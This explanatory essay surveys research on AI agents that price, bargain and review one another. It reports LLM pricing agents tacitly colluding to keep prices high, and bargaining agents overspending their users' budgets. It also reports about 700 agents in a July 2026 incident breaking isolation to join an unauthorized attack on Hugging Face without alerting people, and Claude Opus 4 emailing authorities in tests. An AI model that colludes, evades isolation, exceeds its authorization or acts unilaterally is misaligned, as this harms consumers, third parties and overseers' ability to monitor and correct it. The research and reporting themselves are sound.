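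## How AI agents behave when they bargain, compete or work side by side

Researchers have begun to test whether rival AI systems restrain one another or combine. Most of the evidence comes from pricing, where companies already let software choose what to charge. Sellers' programs restrain each other if they undercut each other's prices. If they stop, each gains more by going along with its rivals than by undercutting them, and customers pay higher prices.

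### Pricing without an agreement

Sellers can keep prices high without communicating if each expects the others to answer a price cut with cuts of their own. Suppose four sellers each earn $20 a day at the price a monopolist would choose and $8 a day when they compete. A seller that undercuts the others earns $34 on the first day, a gain of $14, but then earns $12 less than before on each day of competition that follows. The cut therefore doesn't pay if competition lasts at least two days. These proportions come from a simulated market in Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026).

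In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs can reach such an outcome by themselves. The programs used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score for each price it could charge in each situation, usually picks the price with the best score, and adjusts the scores according to the profit that follows. Two of these programs ended up charging well above the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other cut too, and both then returned to the high price.

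Other economists have argued that some programs settle on high prices only because they haven't tried enough alternatives to discover that undercutting rivals is profitable. Customers pay the same either way, but such a price is less secure because a rival that keeps experimenting could exploit it. Lee also cites some evidence from real markets, a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

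Q-learning programs need a long and costly training period before a firm can use them, but language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, can set prices immediately. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents built on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could write notes for its next round. The instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and did not mention cooperating or retaliating or say that the competitor was also a program.

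The researchers ran 21 markets with each of two versions of the instructions. One version repeated that profit was the priority, while the other mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, but they were higher with the first, and total profits came close to a monopolist's. A manager could easily write the first version without intending collusion.

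Some of the agents' notes warned against starting a price war. To test whether these warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues restarted the markets from early rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more. The agents also tended to answer a competitor's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds. Only 239 of the roughly 88,000 sentences in their notes mentioned a price war, so fear of one is probably just part of the explanation. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that their results also hold with the much newer GPT-5.2.

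### When high prices break down

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, looked for differences between sellers that would stop them from colluding. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, a model that anyone can download. The researchers told "patient" agents to maximize long-term profit and "short-sighted" agents to maximize short-term profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
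|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Retaliation does little to deter a short-sighted agent, and an agent that cannot see its competitor's prices cannot reliably tell when to retaliate. A difference in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model moved to a high price first and the smaller one followed.

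Collusion did not take hold with five sellers, as the standard theory of competition among a few firms predicts. The rise from two sellers to three is more surprising. Part of it may occur because the benchmark, the competitive price, falls as sellers are added. In Lee's market, the monopoly price is about 31 per cent above the competitive price with two sellers and 54 per cent above it with four.

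Firms have little reason to create some of the differences that reduced prices here. For example, few would deliberately give their own agent poorer data. But regulators can limit the data that competitors share, and Keppo and colleagues see their result as support for doing so.

Lee tested AI systems from different developers, the kind of difference that matters most for proposals to have AI systems check one another. Four sellers used the cheapest current models from Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with step-by-step reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Lee ran 20 markets of 200 rounds for each of eleven combinations. The table shows the share of the extra profit available from monopoly that the sellers captured, with 0 per cent for competition and 100 per cent for a perfect monopoly. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05.

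| Sellers' models | Extra profit captured | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers earned little because their prices usually drifted above the monopoly level, which drove customers away and left them worse off than a successful cartel would have.

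Mixing models from different developers did not reliably lower prices. The mixed markets captured an average of 31 per cent of the extra profit, compared with 40 per cent in the uniform markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Which models were present mattered more. Gemini sellers always opened at 3.00, the highest starting price on average, and markets that included them were generally more collusive than one would expect from the uniform markets.

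The market with one model of each kind provides the best evidence that variety helps, but the evidence is weak. Profits were lower than in the uniform markets, but the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the seven mixtures tested, and 3 of the 20 runs still ended near monopoly profits. The market also included a GPT seller, and markets with GPT rarely settled on stable prices, so the lower profits may be due as much to GPT's unsteady pricing as to the number of developers.

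In the mixed markets, sellers that followed price increases earned more than those that led them. DeepSeek sellers earned the most, then Claude, Gemini and GPT. A Gemini seller held a high price while the others charged slightly less and took more customers. Lee points out that a law punishing the firm that raised the price might miss the firm that profited most.

Telling agents not to collude may not be enough. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied pairs of sellers that chose how much to produce. According to Lee's account, instructing the sellers not to collude did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. Keppo and colleagues found that their agents did respond to such an instruction, so its effect seems to depend on the model or the market.

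These sellers could all profit together from high prices, and nobody offered them a reward for exposing one another. The experiments therefore show what AI rivals may do without the kind of rules that Brin and Drexler propose, but they don't show that those rules would fail. The simulated customers were also passive, so the experiments left out the strong buyers that Galbraith relied on.

### Agents that bargain for buyers

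Consumers could use their own AI agents to bargain with sellers' agents. If the better model always won, this would help only people who could afford a good one. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain with one another over real products such as electronics, cars and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had a budget and was told to get the lowest price it could.

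The seller's model affected the discount much more than the buyer's did. When GPT-3.5, the weakest model, was the seller, switching the buyer's model changed the average discount from the retail price by at most 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, switching the seller's model changed it by up to 14.9 points. A consumer with a weak agent may therefore lose a lot when the seller's agent is strong, but paying for a better agent may gain the consumer little when the seller's agent is weak.

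Some agents also failed to protect their users. Zhu and colleagues found buyers' agents that exceeded their budgets or paid more than the retail price, and sellers' agents that accepted less than the wholesale cost. Agents with large budgets tended to settle sooner and get smaller discounts on the same products. A consumer who tells an agent how much they can spend may therefore pay more. All nine models tested are now old, so these mistakes may be less common today.

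Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested newer models with real goods. In December 2025 the company gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then traded for them in four parallel markets, without further human involvement. Two markets used only Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Participants later exchanged the goods from one of the Opus-only markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

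For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost people roughly 12 or 13 per cent, whether they were buying or selling. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the owner and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

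The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 11 of them preferred their Haiku results. This weakens a usual market protection, because people who don't know their agent is bargaining badly have no reason to replace it. But the participants were colleagues trading inexpensive belongings, and people might compare agents more carefully when buying a house.

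A stronger model does not always bargain harder or get more for its user. In a simulated supply chain, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 made more balanced deals than GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model. When there was more profit to divide, buyers using GPT-4o-mini earned significantly more. These findings may differ from Anthropic's result because of the models or the kind of bargain.

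The buyer's bargaining position may matter at least as much as its agent. In the same paper, one side sometimes lost 10 per cent of the deal's value with each round of delay while the other lost 60 per cent. Buyers took 75.5 per cent of the gains when they lost less from delay than the seller did, and 37.4 per cent when they lost more. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that buyers' agents consistently did worse against a monopolist, whichever model they ran on.

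An agent may therefore help consumers more by finding another seller, which improves their outside option, than by bargaining well with the first. Suppose a product costs a shop $60 and another shop sells it for $100. If the agent and the first shop split the $40 difference equally, the consumer pays $80. A more skilful agent that gets 60 per cent of the difference would reduce the price to $76. An agent that gets only half, but finds the product elsewhere for $80, would reduce it to $70. But this requires another seller that charges less, and the pricing experiments give some reason to doubt that sellers' agents will undercut each other.

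Giving each consumer a better agent does not by itself create countervailing power, because a large seller loses almost nothing when one customer leaves. A company whose agents bargained for a million customers together could threaten to take them all elsewhere, much as an insurer threatens to send its members to another hospital. But that company would be a powerful intermediary, and its customers would benefit only if it had to compete for them.

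*Institutional AI* describes a 2026 study by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learned, without any agreement, to exploit biases in AI shopping agents in ways that harmed consumers. For example, if an agent tends to choose the first product in a list, a platform could charge sellers for that place, and the seller that buys it could raise its price. A consumer whose agent has such a bias may do worse than one who shops without an agent.

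### Checks that make the same mistakes

Even AI systems that never collude may be poor checks on one another if they miss the same things. Suppose that two AI reviewers each miss 100 of 1,000 dangerous flaws. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second will miss 10 of the 100 flaws that the first missed. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.39, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, it will miss about 45 of them. The second reviewer is still useful, but it lets through more than four times as many of these flaws as an independent one would.

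That correlation is the average that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured among nine AI judges. The paper estimated how many independent judges would be worth as much as the whole panel, using a standard formula:

effective number = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more of the same kind would help little, since even a hundred would be equivalent to only about 2.5.

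All nine AI judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. In about half of those shared errors, the judges saw a contradiction where the correct answer was something else. Some of the "correct" answers may be wrong, which would make the judges look more alike than they are. Even so, the size of a majority among AI judges is a poor measure of how far to trust their answer.

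Using different developers' models does not remove the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By the same formula, the three models together were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The comparison may exaggerate how much more alike the models are, because the human figures come from earlier research and any well-informed forecasters will be wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

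*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, as did models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. The measure looked only at cases where both models were wrong, so it did not count agreement on correct answers. If this pattern continues, AI reviewers will make fewer mistakes as they improve, but a second reviewer will catch a smaller share of those that remain.

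Judges can also be biased towards models like themselves. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. If AI critics were used to choose between rival plans, a critic might therefore prefer a flawed plan because it resembled what the critic would have written.

Models that make the same mistakes can still behave differently. In Lee's experiment, DeepSeek sellers often undercut each other while Claude sellers usually settled on a high price, although both had the same instructions. Copies of one model can behave almost identically. All 220 Claude sellers across the markets opened at exactly 2.50. Models from different developers may therefore provide some real rivalry, even if they are weaker checks on each other's facts and reasoning.

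### The July 2026 attack and the agents that refused

Agents have also acted together outside simulated markets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated when they should have been working in isolation. About 700 of them joined an unauthorized attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

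These agents ran on a few models from a single developer, and many of them had the same problem, a test they couldn't pass honestly. The case is therefore better evidence of how copies with a common interest behave than of how rivals do.

These agents' cooperation is worrying in one respect that Galbraith's examples are not. Farmers' cooperatives and union campaigns often failed because people took the benefits without contributing. METR noticed no such free-riding among the agents. Many shared what they had learned even when it didn't help with their own tasks, and some risked failing those tasks to help the group. If AI agents can organize this easily, free-riding, which is one of the main obstacles to collusion among humans, may do little to stop them from colluding.

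The agents did not all behave alike, even though they came from one developer and were in the same situation. One concluded that the activity was malicious and refused to take part. Another held back from a step that could have disrupted Hugging Face's machines, but continued with the rest of the attack. When an agent asked the others whether it should email an outsider to get access to private data, one vetoed the idea on ethical grounds, and the first agent dropped it.

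The veto worked because the first agent had asked for consent and was willing to accept a refusal. The agent that declined to join the attack did not stop it, because hundreds of others were enough to carry it out. To stop a plan that can go ahead without its help, an agent has to report the plan to somebody who can intervene.

No agent is known to have alerted people or reported outside the group. METR searched about 1,300 records of the agents' work and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. One agent called for urgent containment after finding an exposed security key, but it sent the warning to the other agents. The agents that saw no easy way to report might have reported if given one, but METR did not test this.

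METR's investigators also had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, because there was too much material for people to read. These agents included GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. METR acknowledged that it would have been hard to tell if GPT-5.6 had misled its investigators. The search may therefore have missed some refusals and reports, as well as some misconduct.

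AI systems sometimes report wrongdoing when their instructions encourage initiative. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 was told to take initiative and had the means to act. When it learned of serious misconduct by its users, it often took bold action, including emailing journalists and law enforcement. This shows that a model can act against the people it works for, but the wrongdoers in these tests were users, not other AI systems that could offer it something in return for silence.
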